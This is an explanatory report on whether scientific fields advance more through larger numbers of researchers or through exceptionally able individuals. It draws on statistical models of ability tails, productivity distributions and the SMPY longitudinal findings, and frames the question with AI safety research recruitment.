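# Numbers or exceptional ability: what scientific progress depends on, from mathematics to AI safety research

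## What would it mean for a science to depend on its ablest people, or on its numbers?

A research field can advance because more people enter it, or because unusually gifted people work in it. Which matters more affects how many students a department should admit, whether a funder should back a few people heavily or many people lightly, and how high a laboratory should set its hiring bar. People who want more research on AI safety, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to limit the harm they could do, face the same choice. They can search for a handful of exceptional thinkers, or train and pay a much larger number of competent ones.

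Cognitive ability here means what tests of reasoning measure, whatever mixture of nature and training produced it. Skill at research also takes knowledge, persistence and judgement about which problems to attempt. Psychologists express ability as a distance from the population's average in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of spread. IQ tests set the average at 100 and one SD at 15 points, so a person at +2 SD has an IQ of 130 and one at +3 SD has 145. The ability tail is the small part of the population far above the average.

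The phrase "able to do frontier research" can mean able to enter a field, which involves learning its methods, following its current papers and holding down a job in it. It can also mean able to produce usable results that other researchers build on, or able to change the field's direction by posing a problem or inventing a method that others take up. These may require quite different levels of ability. So one person may be right that only a few dozen people alive can do frontier research in some subject, and another may be right that many thousands can. The first usually has changes of direction in mind, and the second is probably thinking of usable results.

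### Counting people in the tail

In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above the mean, and 0.135% are more than three above it. Among ten million adults, that is roughly 227,500 and 13,500 people. If a field that has recruited only above three standard deviations lowers its threshold to two, it can draw on 214,000 more people, or about 16 for each person who met the old threshold.

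The more exclusive a field has been, the more people it gains, relative to its size, by lowering its bar a little. Lowering the bar from +4 to +3 SD adds about 42 people for each one already above it, while lowering it from +2 to +1 SD adds only six.

If we only count people, then, the case for numbers is much stronger. But this treats everyone above the bar as equally productive, which those who think science depends on its ablest people deny.

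### When output rises with ability

A simple model makes the disagreement precise. It assumes that a person's expected research output is exp(kz), where z is the person's ability in standard deviations (SD) and k is a constant. Each additional SD then multiplies expected output by e^k, which this report calls the ability slope. If the slope is 2, a person at +3 SD produces on average twice as much as a person at +2. A slope of 1 means that ability makes no difference to expected output.

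To find the total output of everyone above a bar t, add up exp(kz) over all those people, weighting each level of ability by how common it is. The bell curve's height at z is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the quantity to add up is exp(kz − z²/2). Completing the square turns this into

exp(k²/2) × exp(−(z − k)²/2).

The left-hand factor is a constant. The right-hand factor is a bell curve of the same width as the original, centred on k instead of zero. So people lie on a bell curve centred on the average person, and output lies on the same curve moved k SDs to the right. Total output above the bar is therefore proportional to Φ(k − t), where Φ(x) is the cumulative normal distribution, the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

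If output rises 1.55-fold per SD, the slope k is about 0.44. People above +2 SD then produce Φ(−1.56), or 0.0592, of all output, and people above +3 SD produce Φ(−2.56), or 0.0052. Those between +2 and +3 SD produce the difference, 0.0540, which is about ten times as much as those above +3 SD. If output instead rises tenfold per SD, k is about 2.30, and the two shares become Φ(0.30), or 0.619, and Φ(−0.70), or 0.243. Those between +2 and +3 SD then produce 0.376, only about 1.5 times as much as those above +3 SD.

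The same calculation for a range of slopes gives the following.

| Output multiplies per SD by | Total output of the +2 to +3 group, relative to the group above +3 | Output per person in the +2 to +3 group, relative to a person above +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ability makes no difference) | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| 1.55 | 10.4 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.10 |

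Two people can agree on every headcount in the previous section and still reach opposite conclusions because they assume different slopes. For most fields, nobody has measured the slope well, though rough estimates exist for machine learning.

The less able group produces more in total than the more able one in every row. The more able group would pull ahead only if output rose about fifteenfold per SD, which is very steep. These totals assume that a field can absorb 16 times as many people, which it often can't, because laboratories have a fixed number of desks and experienced supervisors have limited hours. The right-hand column is the relevant one when places are scarce. At a tenfold slope, each place that goes to someone from the lower group yields a tenth of what it might have. The middle column matters more if places are plentiful and the shortage is of willing people.

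The right-hand column also gives the rate of quality-quantity substitution, which is how many ordinary researchers it takes to do the work of one exceptional researcher. At a slope of 1.55, three people from the lower group replace two from the upper, and at a slope of ten, about ten replace one.

A steep slope also makes output heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for a far larger share of the total than they would under a normal curve. This can happen even when ability itself is normally distributed. If output rises tenfold per SD of ability, the 2.3% of people above +2 SD produce 62% of the total, compared with 6% if it rises 1.55-fold.

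We can't reverse this argument and infer the slope from the measured inequality of scientific output, because other things can also make output more unequal. In *Superstars and Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides on labour economics, Autor (2026) credits the economist Michael Sattinger with the point that earnings can be far more skewed than the abilities behind them. Earnings depend on both ability and the job, and assigning able people to the best jobs magnifies the importance of ability. Something similar could well happen in science if slightly better researchers get much better equipment, students and colleagues.

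### Adding up, picking the best, or needing everyone

All of this assumed that a field's output is the sum of what its members produce, but contributions can combine in other ways. The University of Oregon's *Task performance* summarises the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks. In additive tasks, every member's work counts towards the total. In disjunctive tasks, the group does as well as its best member, and in conjunctive tasks, only as well as its worst.

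The table above applies where total output is the sum of each researcher's contributions, as is roughly true of cataloguing species or testing a long list of drug candidates. In such work, doubling the number of equally able researchers doubles the output, minus any losses to coordination.

Where only the best counts, greater numbers may not make up for lesser ability. The Minneapolis Fed's *perfectly competitive superstars* recounts the economist Sherwin Rosen's observation that "a succession of mediocre singers" does not amount to one outstanding performance. Autor's slides describe the same obstacle as an indivisibility, in that nobody can combine many workers into one "super-worker". Similarly, if proving a theorem requires one person to hold all of it in mind at once, a group of less able people may never prove it.

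A larger population helps less in such a case than one might think. The ability of the best person among N people drawn at random from a normal distribution is approximately √(2 ln N) SDs above the mean. This gives 5.26 for one million people and 5.39 for two million, so doubling the population raises the best person's ability by about 0.13 SD, or two IQ points. In the exponential model, that increases output by 6% at a slope of 1.55 and by about 35% at a slope of ten. In an additive field, doubling the population would increase output by 100%.

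The formula is an upper limit, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) has a short proof. If one multiplies each of N scores by a positive number δ and exponentiates, the largest result cannot exceed the sum of the results, so the expected maximum is at most (ln N)/δ + δ/2. Choosing δ = √(2 ln N) minimizes this bound, at √(2 ln N). *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper that uses the same quantity, gives a finer approximation. It lowers the figure for one million people by about 0.4 SD, to roughly 4.9, but hardly changes the gain from doubling the number of people. For eight billion people, the finer approximation puts the expected best at about 6.4 SD.

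These gains come from enlarging the whole population from which a field draws. Lowering the bar from +3 to +2 SD helps even less, because if ability alone decides who is best, the best member was already above the old bar, and the people added below it don't change who that is.

That conclusion is a bit too quick, though, because what counts in science is the best work, and the ablest person need not produce it. Luck, background and choice of problem all matter, so each further researcher adds another chance of producing it, though perhaps a smaller one. An essay in the newsletter Experimental History calls science a "strong-link problem", one where overall quality depends on the best work and bad work hardly matters in the long run. The essay argues against stricter selection on these grounds, because peer review and competitive grants, which are meant to keep out the worst work, also keep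 out some of the best, since reviewers tend to turn down what is novel or risky. How strong this argument is depends on how well anyone can spot the best in advance. A strong-link field could be tiny if entrance tests and hiring panels did this reliably, but otherwise it has to let in many people to be sure of including the few who will do the best work. Others must also recognise good work once it exists. The University of Oregon's summary attaches the same condition to disjunctive tasks, where a group matches its best member only if it recognises who that is.

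A reader of the essay objected that much of science is an "average-level" problem, because doctors and other practitioners rely on many small empirical findings and need the typical study to be sound. This seems right, and it means one discipline can be strong-link in its theory and additive in its routine measurements.

In the remaining case, each person needs the others. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models this case and takes its name from the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production consists of several tasks, and a worker's skill is the average share of the product's full value that survives when that worker does a task. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' skills multiplied together. With ten tasks and a skill of 0.95 at each, the product keeps 60% of its value. With a skill of 0.90 at each, it keeps 35%. With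 one worker of skill 0.50 and nine of 0.95, it keeps 32%, so one weak member does more damage in this example than a slight decline in everyone.

Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within one chain of production, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. More people still help, because a firm can set up more chains, but they don't make any one chain better. The model also implies that highly skilled people gain most from highly skilled colleagues and so end up working together. If a field like this admits less skilled people, they add to its output when they form their own teams, though less per head, but could lower its total output if they are spread among the existing teams.

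Kremer's variant with sequential stages softens this. When workers can detect a mistake and stop before wasting more effort, the most skilled people belong in the last stages, where errors destroy the most value. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. Here a few exceptional people and many competent ones complement each other, so a shortage of either limits what the other can do.

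Which of these patterns fits a given science is an empirical question, and intuition can mislead. *The Task Space*, a paper on when teams outperform individuals, cites a 1940 study of puzzle-solving which concluded that groups do better on tasks "requiring definite originality and insight", where one might have expected a brilliant individual to do better.

### Where the model is weakest

The bell curve in these calculations is partly a convention. Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin from the publisher of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, explains that all the major tests fit the results of their reference sample to a normal curve. A score of +3 SD therefore records how rare a performance is, and the step from +2 to +3 may not be the same amount of reasoning power as the step from +1 to +2. Older tests divided a child's mental age by the child's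 actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old scored 150. Practitioners who used a modified version of that scale found far more very high scores than a normal curve predicts. A slope "per SD" therefore depends on how the test is scored, and it may not stay constant across the whole range.

Tests also have too few hard questions for the ablest people. According to Ruf, no adult test before the 2003 Stanford-Binet could adequately tell highly able adults apart. Her claim appears in a publisher's bulletin, which has an interest in making it, but the problem is well known. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, ninth-graders took a test version meant for high-ability pupils of their age, and up to about 5% got perfect scores on each part. Such ceilings make the correlation between ability and achievement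 look smaller than it is. In *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, Schneider and Krüger (2026) gave two test batteries to 36 mathematically gifted pupils in Germany. Most of the IQ measures did not differ significantly between the batteries, but Schneider and Krüger warn that composite scores diverge enough to need individual interpretation. They also cite earlier work in which different batteries produced similar group averages but significantly different scores for 12 to 38% of individuals. Most IQ tests stop at 160, or +4 SD, and any claim about what happens beyond that point is extrapolation.

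The larger difficulty is that ability is one trait among several. Schneider and Krüger review evidence that IQ alone does not capture even mathematical giftedness, and research draws on a wider range of traits than school mathematics does. Suppose that output rises tenfold for each SD of research skill, and that research skill is normally distributed and has a correlation of r with tested ability. Expected output then rises by a factor of 10^r for each SD of tested ability. This slope is about 3.2 when r is 0.5 and 1.55 when r is 0.19. The two slopes in the worked example could therefore both be true of a single field that depends heavily on exceptional researchers, if a reasoning test would do little to identify them.

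## How unevenly is scientific output spread among scientists, and why?

Most scientists publish little and a few publish a great deal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, counted papers per author in chemistry and physics. He found that the number of authors falls roughly with the square of the number of papers:

authors with n papers = C / n²

Here C is the number of authors with exactly one paper. If C is 100, about 25 authors have two papers, 11 have three and one has ten. In total, 155 authors have ten papers or fewer, and they wrote 294 papers. The 13 authors with five or more papers are 8% of this group and wrote 30% of the papers. The exponent differs somewhat between disciplines.

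Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed in 1963 that half of a field's papers come from the square root of the number of its authors. Ten people would write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people would write half in a field of 10,000. The rule follows approximately from Lotka's formula if there is no limit on how many papers one author can write. If C authors wrote one paper each, about C/n authors wrote at least n papers, so the most prolific author wrote about C papers and the total is about C ln C. The √C authors with at least √C papers each wrote C ln C − C ln √C of these, which is half. But in a field with 10,000 one-paper authors, someone would have to have written about 10,000 papers. Later counts have mostly contradicted the rule.

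### Which curve fits

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) found that a power law fitted individual performance better than a normal curve in 186 of 198 samples, which covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Under a power law, the number of people at each level of output falls as a fixed power of that output, as in Lotka's formula. Psychologists who study work had long assumed that performance follows a normal curve.

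Their data covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields, scored by how many articles they published in their field's five highest-impact journals from January 2000 to June 2009. In agriculture, 460 of 25,006 researchers had ten or more such articles, where a normal curve predicts about 35. Agricultural researchers averaged 1.91 articles with a standard deviation of 2.54, so the top 158 (the square root of 25,006) can't have had more than about 11% of the total, far below the half that Price's rule predicts. Counting whole careers and all journals would probably raise that figure.

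Fitting the data better than a normal curve is easy, though, because a normal curve with agriculture's mean and spread would give 23% of researchers fewer than zero articles. Nobody in the sample could score below one, because O'Boyle and Aguinis found their researchers by looking for authors in those journals. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew may come from the choice of measures. According to Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, their main demonstration concerned sampling from only the upper tail. Among people more than two standard deviations above the mean on a normal curve, 94% are within three standard deviations of it, so such a group looks skewed even though the population isn't.

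Aguinis later revised his power-law claim. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples, including the same 54 research fields. A pure power law fit best in only five samples. In 75% of the samples, the best-fitting distribution had an exponential tail, meaning that very high outputs are rarer than a power law predicts. Among the research fields, 34 best fit a power law with an exponential cutoff, nine a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of output follows a normal curve), and three a pure power law.

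These totals make the evidence against the lognormal look stronger than it is. Comparing fit directly settled which curve was best in only 13 research fields, and in nine of those, including mathematics, it was the lognormal. For the other fields, Joo and colleagues used tie-breaking rules that favour less flexible curves, which counts against the lognormal. In their defence, the last of these rules raised the share of correct answers in simulations from 58% to 91%. Still, other data also point to the lognormal. Zener (1970) showed that Lotka's figures depart from a power law among the most prolific authors. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) found that a lognormal fits the publication counts of 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship and had written 2.4 million articles.

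### Several skills that multiply

A lognormal distribution appears whenever many independent factors multiply. William Shockley, who shared the Nobel prize for the transistor, used this to explain why research staff differ so much in productivity. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reported that some people publish at least fifty times as fast as others. According to an ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, both papers and patents followed a lognormal distribution across the laboratories he examined.

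Shockley supposed that a researcher must get through eight steps to publish a paper:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist in making changes

If p₁ is a person's chance of getting through the first step, p₂ their chance of getting through the second, and so on, their rate of publishing is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. Someone who is only 50% better than average at each step therefore publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as the average person. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, so output tends towards a lognormal distribution.

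Suppose the eight skills vary independently, and a person one SD above the average at any of them is 35% better at it. The logarithm of output then has an SD of about 0.85. The most productive tenth of researchers would write about 33% of all papers, according to the same formula for shares of output as in the exponential model.

Output is much more unequal when it depends on the product of many skills than when it depends on only two. All eight skills in the example above would give the top 1% of people 7% of the total, while two would give them slightly less than the share they would have if output followed the positive half of a normal curve, which is about 3.5%. People sometimes say that a product of just two traits, such as intelligence and effort, is enough to make output heavy-tailed. A commenter on the forum post *How much does performance differ between people* objected that a distribution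 can be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense and still be fairly equal.

In this model, the effect of cognitive ability depends on how many of the eight steps it helps with. If one more SD of ability makes a person 15% better at three steps, the ability slope is 1.15³, or about 1.5. If it helps equally with all eight, the slope is about 3.1. Reasoning presumably matters a lot for choosing a problem and recognising a result, but it's less clear that it helps with resubmitting a rejected paper. A researcher who is bad at one step can also find a collaborator who is good at it, as one commenter on the blog post pointed out.

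Shockley, who later promoted eugenics, also considered the possibility that thinking power itself is lognormally distributed because ideas combine multiplicatively. The shape of the output distribution fits this explanation equally well.

### Success that feeds on itself

An early paper also helps its author get a good post, which brings students, equipment and grants, and these lead to more papers. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists* (Petersen, Wang and Stanley, 2009) notes that paper tallies and citation counts influence decisions about postdoctoral positions, junior faculty posts and tenure. Price developed a similar idea mathematically for citations, with each paper attracting new ones in proportion to those it already has.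 Such processes are generally called cumulative advantage.

Feedback from past output can produce great inequality even among identical researchers. In a simple model, a thousand researchers start with one paper each, and every new paper goes to one of them at random, with a probability proportional to the number that person already has. In the long run, the top tenth have about 33% of the papers, the same share that eight varying skills produced without feedback.

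Frota and colleagues provide some evidence that feedback matters in practice. They compared researchers of similar career age and found that inequality in publications rises steadily as careers advance. If people published at different but fixed rates, inequality should level off or fall, because short runs of good and bad luck would average out. So the rates themselves seem to diverge. Feedback would make them diverge, but so would differences in how fast people learn, or some researchers moving into administration.

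The classification by Joo and colleagues suggests the opposite. They associate exponential tails with people who each add to their output at a steady rate that varies from person to person, and lognormal tails with feedback between past and future output. Most of their samples fall into the steady-rate group. But their research data cover less than ten years of publishing in a few journals, which is perhaps too short a period for feedback to show. Inferring a cause from the shape of a distribution is risky in any case, since Shockley's model produces a lognormal without feedback.

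### Luck, and a personal factor

Chance has a lot to do with which papers succeed. In 2016 the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of that person's papers, from first to last. Scientists often do their best-known work in their busiest years, but on this account only because they write more papers then.

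If luck were everything, nobody would write highly cited papers again and again, yet some people do. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

citations to a paper = Q × p.

In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), p is a random number that differs from paper to paper, while Q stays fixed for each scientist. Both follow lognormal distributions. *Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to measure researchers' influence, gives a formula for estimating Q that averages the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracts the average logarithm of p, and exponentiates the result. If a scientist's papers typically get 20 citations and the typical value of p is 10, then Q is 2.

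Doubling Q doubles the expected citations of a scientist's best paper. Writing twice as many papers helps less, because it only adds draws of p. If the logarithm of p has a standard deviation of one, going from 50 papers to 100 raises the best paper's expected citations by about 30%. The model also explains why citations are more concentrated than papers. A scientist's total citations depend on the number of papers multiplied by Q, and both vary between people.

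Q is calculated entirely from citations, so it reflects anything that raises citations across all of a scientist's papers. That includes talent, such as cognitive ability and research taste, but also a famous supervisor, a well-funded laboratory, a fashionable subject and a name that readers recognise. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which applies the model to other creative work, defines Q neutrally as a personal parameter that depends only on the success of someone's earlier works.

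Another reason for caution is that Q may not be fixed. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that the Q model captures differences between people but can't account for how impact changes within a career. A model that includes temporary periods of higher impact reproduced the Q model's predictions across scientists and better described changes within careers. Adults' reasoning ability changes little over a few years, so something else must start and end these streaks.

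Repeated success may also not require talent at all. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* builds on evidence from repeated misprints that about 80% of citations are copied from other papers' reference lists. A simple model in which scientists cite at random and copy one another's references can't explain why some people succeed repeatedly, but according to the paper, an extended version can. This makes repeated success weaker evidence for talent than it first appears, though it doesn't refute the talent explanation.

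### What the counts miss

All these studies measure something other than contribution to science. Shared authorship is perhaps the worst problem. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author of a paper full credit, so the head of a laboratory whose ten students each write one paper gets ten papers if the head's name is on all of them. In the Brazilian data, a researcher with ten times as many papers has on average about twenty times as many coauthors. A very long publication list is therefore partly a record of other people's work, whether output attracts collaborators or collaborators raise output. Frota and colleagues infer that the first effect is stronger, but they describe their method as lightweight, since it uses neither experiments nor the order of events. They also cite an earlier study of economists in which coauthorship did raise output.

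Average output also differs between fields. Astronomers in O'Boyle and Aguinis's data averaged 3.10 articles and physicists 1.18, probably more because of the choice of journals and the customs of authorship than because of a difference in productivity. Pooling such fields creates inequality that doesn't come from differences between individuals. *Top performers and top journals* (2026), a study of Polish scientists from 1992 to 2021, avoids this by ranking people within their own discipline and within six-year periods. It also gives extra weight to articles in prestigious journals. That seems reasonable if those journals publish better work, but it makes the result depend on how much extra weight they get.

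Citations partly adjust for quality. But *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) notes that a discovery's recognition depends on timing, chance and the place of publication as well as its intrinsic value. Citation counts also miss routine work that gets little credit for making a later breakthrough possible.

Most of these datasets also leave out people who published nothing. Lotka's authors had all written at least one paper, and the Brazilian study required ten papers and a publishing career of at least ten years. Such data can show how much productive scientists differ, but not how much ability it takes to become one.

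### Telling the explanations apart

*Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) found high inequality in publications among authors at several computing conferences. The possible reasons it lists are smarter scientists, good incentives, a lack of resources in poorer countries, personal bias and bad incentives. The distribution alone doesn't show which of these explain the inequality.

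Some comparisons could help separate scientists' ability from advantages such as money and prestige. Applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed it should have almost the same ability, so a gap that opens between them later would be due to the money or the prestige. If scientists' Q stays the same when they move to a worse laboratory, it probably reflects something about them, though they would also bring their reputation. Experts could judge new work without knowing who wrote it, to separate skill from reputation.

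None of this would show that cognitive ability is the cause, because a lasting personal advantage might equally come from persistence or good judgement about problems. Assessing the role of cognitive ability requires test scores from before people had careers and records of what they later achieved, including people who left science or never entered it.

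## Among very able people, does still higher ability predict more scientific achievement?

Some psychologists believe in a threshold hypothesis, which holds that beyond some level, further cognitive ability adds nothing to creative achievement. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) name Gardner, MacKinnon and Renzulli among those who have suggested such a threshold. According to Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, the usual figure is an IQ of 120 (+1.33 SD), which about 9% of people exceed. If the hypothesis were true, the ability slope would be 1 above that level, and a field would gain nothing by choosing a researcher at +4 SD over one at +2 SD.

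A weaker version holds that ability is necessary for creative achievement but not sufficient. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (2021), a review of how scientists develop, cites evidence that people with below-average reasoning in childhood rarely go on to creative achievement, and that high ability in childhood doesn't guarantee it. But achievement could still rise with ability at every level, so this evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that extra ability stops helping above some point.

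The review finds little evidence for the stronger claim either. Many scholars credit it to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, writing in 1967, but he could not find support for it. Several of the studies that reported a threshold had small samples, and the level of the threshold varied between studies. Larger studies found no threshold.

Much of this research measures creativity with tests of divergent thinking, which ask for as many unusual ideas as possible, a task very different from doing research. For creative achievement in science, the review cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.19 with cognitive ability, which is so low that a tenfold slope for research skill could go undetected. But the meta-analysis relied mostly on a questionnaire in which people report their own achievements, and it left out samples of gifted students.

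In 2021 the psychologists Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a level above which higher ability scores stop helping with outcomes such as education, occupation and health. They found none in four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. These samples represent the whole population, so they are good for testing a threshold at an IQ of 120 but poor for testing one much higher. On a normal curve, only about 66 of the participants would score more than three standard deviations above the mean.

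### Testing twelve-year-olds and waiting

The best evidence on people of extremely high ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971. Its researchers gave children under 13 the SAT, an American college entrance exam for pupils about five years older. Few of the children come close to a perfect score, so the SAT can distinguish between children who would all score near the top on tests for their own age.

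American talent searches invite pupils who score in the top 3% on ordinary school tests to sit the exam. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) describes four cohorts, totalling more than 5,000 people, that SMPY recruited this way between 1972 and 1997. At that time, a score of 500 in mathematics or 430 in the verbal part put a child in the top 1 in 200, and 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part put a child in the top 1 in 10,000.

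Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, argue that earlier researchers saw a threshold above which more ability made no difference because their studies could not have detected a difference there. A proper test needs an exam hard enough to separate people within the top 1%, a large sample, decades of follow-up, and outcomes that are rare even among able people. If nearly everyone in a sample finishes college, for example, graduation rates can't show whether the most able do better.

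SMPY meets these conditions. Lubinski and Benbow's main comparison divides about 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their combined SAT score. After more than 25 years, 13.2% of the top quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. The top quarter were also more likely to have an income in the top 5% of the US population (10.5% against 4.8%). Lubinski and colleagues summarise a second analysis, which used only the mathematics scores of 1,975 participants. By age 33, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents, and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked US universities.

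The most able quarter were nearly three times as likely as the least able quarter to hold a patent, but 87% of them held none. The least able quarter were no more likely than the average American to have a high income, although they were only in their thirties and many would later earn more.

The patent figures also allow a rough estimate of how steeply patenting rises with ability. On a normal curve, the bottom quarter of the top 1% averages about +2.4 SD. SMPY recruited heavily from the extreme tail, so its top quarter is probably closer to 1 in 10,000, or +3.7 SD. If that 1.3 SD gap multiplies the patent rate by 2.75, each SD multiplies it by about 2.2.

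The slope below the top 1% seems to be about the same as the slope within it. About 1% of American adults hold a patent, so the bottom quarter of the top 1% has 4.8 times the average rate. In the exponential model, a person z standard deviations above the mean in ability has exp(kz − k²/2) times the average output, and the slope, e^k, is the factor by which output rises with each standard deviation. For the bottom quarter, at z = 2.4, a ratio of 4.8 implies a slope of about 2.2. If ability stopped mattering above a threshold near an IQ of 120, the slope within the top 1% would be about 1.

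I wouldn't rely much on the exact number, because someone with one patent counts the same as someone with forty, and men, who hold most patents, outnumbered women three to one in the most able SMPY cohort. But a slope of about two would mean that people between +2 and +3 SD produce about eight times as much in total as those above +3 SD.

The same figures imply that the top 1% in ability make up only about 5 to 13% of patent holders, since between 4.8% and 13.2% of that group hold patents, compared with 1% of all adults. The top 1% may hold a larger share of the important patents, but these data don't measure that.

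### What a high score leads to

A high score at twelve can itself bring a child opportunities. Talent searches invite high scorers to summer programmes where they complete a full high-school course, such as algebra or chemistry, in three weeks. Some of the gap between the quarters could therefore be cumulative advantage, with early recognition leading to better teaching, universities and first jobs.

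*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tested part of this explanation by comparing 1,586 SMPY participants only with others whose highest degree was at the same level (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, participants with higher mathematics scores from before age 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. According to Lubinski and Benbow, similar results hold after controlling for the calibre of the university.

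So ability matters for more than getting people into doctoral programmes. The comparison is fairly demanding, since it excludes whatever able people gain by earning more degrees. It can't rule out subtler advantages, such as a mentor who took an interest in a child with a remarkable score.

The kind of ability matters as well as the amount. In the late 1970s, 563 SMPY participants also took tests of spatial ability, which is skill at picturing and mentally rotating objects. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Their mathematics and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of work they had produced, and adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. Participants with publications in science and engineering tended to score highly on all three. Ferriman Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) write in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* that the level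 of ability predicts how much people achieve, and the pattern predicts in what field. Selecting people for a science only by mathematics and verbal tests will therefore miss some of those best suited to it.

### One in ten thousand

Lubinski and colleagues compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before age 13 with 586 former students of leading American doctoral programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. Both groups were in their mid-thirties.

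| Outcome by the mid-thirties | Top 0.01% at age 12 | Elite graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (including medicine and law) | 52% | 78% |
| At least one patent | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| Medical degree, income of $100,000 or more, or tenure-track post at a top-50 university | 43.2% | 29.6% |

In SMPY's first two cohorts, which covered the top 1%, 28% of men and 24% of women earned doctorates. The rate in the top 0.01% was roughly double that.

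The two groups were about equally likely to have tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities. Lubinski and colleagues rightly find it remarkable that one exam before the age of 13 predicts this as well as admission to an elite doctoral programme does. But the graduate students were more likely to hold a patent. In the group chosen by the exam, only 19.0% held one even among those who qualified through their mathematics score. The graduate students did better because they had already chosen science or engineering and shown that they were good at it, while many of the others went into business, law or medicine.

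Vanderbilt University (2014) reports that among 320 people in the top 0.01% in ability, only 44% had doctorates and 11.3% had tenure by age 38. Together they had written 392 refereed STEM publications, or about 1.2 each. Lubinski and Benbow add that 15% held a patent and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university.

Duke University ran a separate talent search, and 259 of its participants had scores as high as these. They did somewhat less well than the SMPY group on most measures, with 37% earning doctorates and 9% holding patents. But 39% had a peer-reviewed publication, against 24% in the SMPY group, so perhaps the two studies counted publications differently. Both groups earned doctorates at a far higher rate than the general population, where under 2% have one.

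Most people in the top 0.01% of ability never work in science, so a field that wants more of them could do better by persuading them to join than by improving its tests. But such recruitment can't go far, because a country with 200 million adults has only about 20,000 of these people, and every other demanding profession is trying to hire them too.

### After everyone has passed the same test

Ability correlates less strongly with achievement when one studies only people already selected for ability, an effect called range restriction. This is partly why a scientist in a good department may get the impression that ability hardly matters, since the most successful colleagues don't seem cleverer than the rest.

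Suppose ability and achievement have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population. Among people above +2 SD in ability, the spread of ability is only about a third as wide, and the correlation falls to 0.19. Each further SD of ability still brings half an SD more achievement on average, but luck and other traits vary as much as before, so they account for more of the differences in achievement. Kell and Wai argue in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that studies of experts often miss the effects of ability for a related reason: they include too few people from the far right of the distribution.

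*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) studied what distinguishes people after such a selection. In 1992, SMPY surveyed 714 first- and second-year doctoral students at American universities ranked in the top 15 for their STEM field. About 25 years later, 152 of them (21%) had become "STEM leaders", the paper's term for people who met any of several criteria, including a tenured post at a research-intensive university, at least 75 publications, at least 20 patents, or at least $2.75 million in grants from two federal agencies.

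As students, the future leaders already showed small to moderate differences from their classmates in interests, values and personality. They focused more exclusively on their careers and worked longer hours. Their schooling was much like their classmates', and they were about as likely to have been in programmes for gifted children.

McCabe and colleagues' abstract doesn't list ability among the things that separated leaders from the rest, but *Developmental Histories* summarises the study as finding that cognitive aptitudes mattered too. I think we can learn little from the study either way, because it measured ability with the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The students averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative part, with a standard deviation of 58. If those scores had followed a normal curve with no maximum, about one student in six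 would have scored above 800. McCabe and colleagues found such ceiling effects on every part of the exam. The Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems most contestants can't solve, would have separated these students better.

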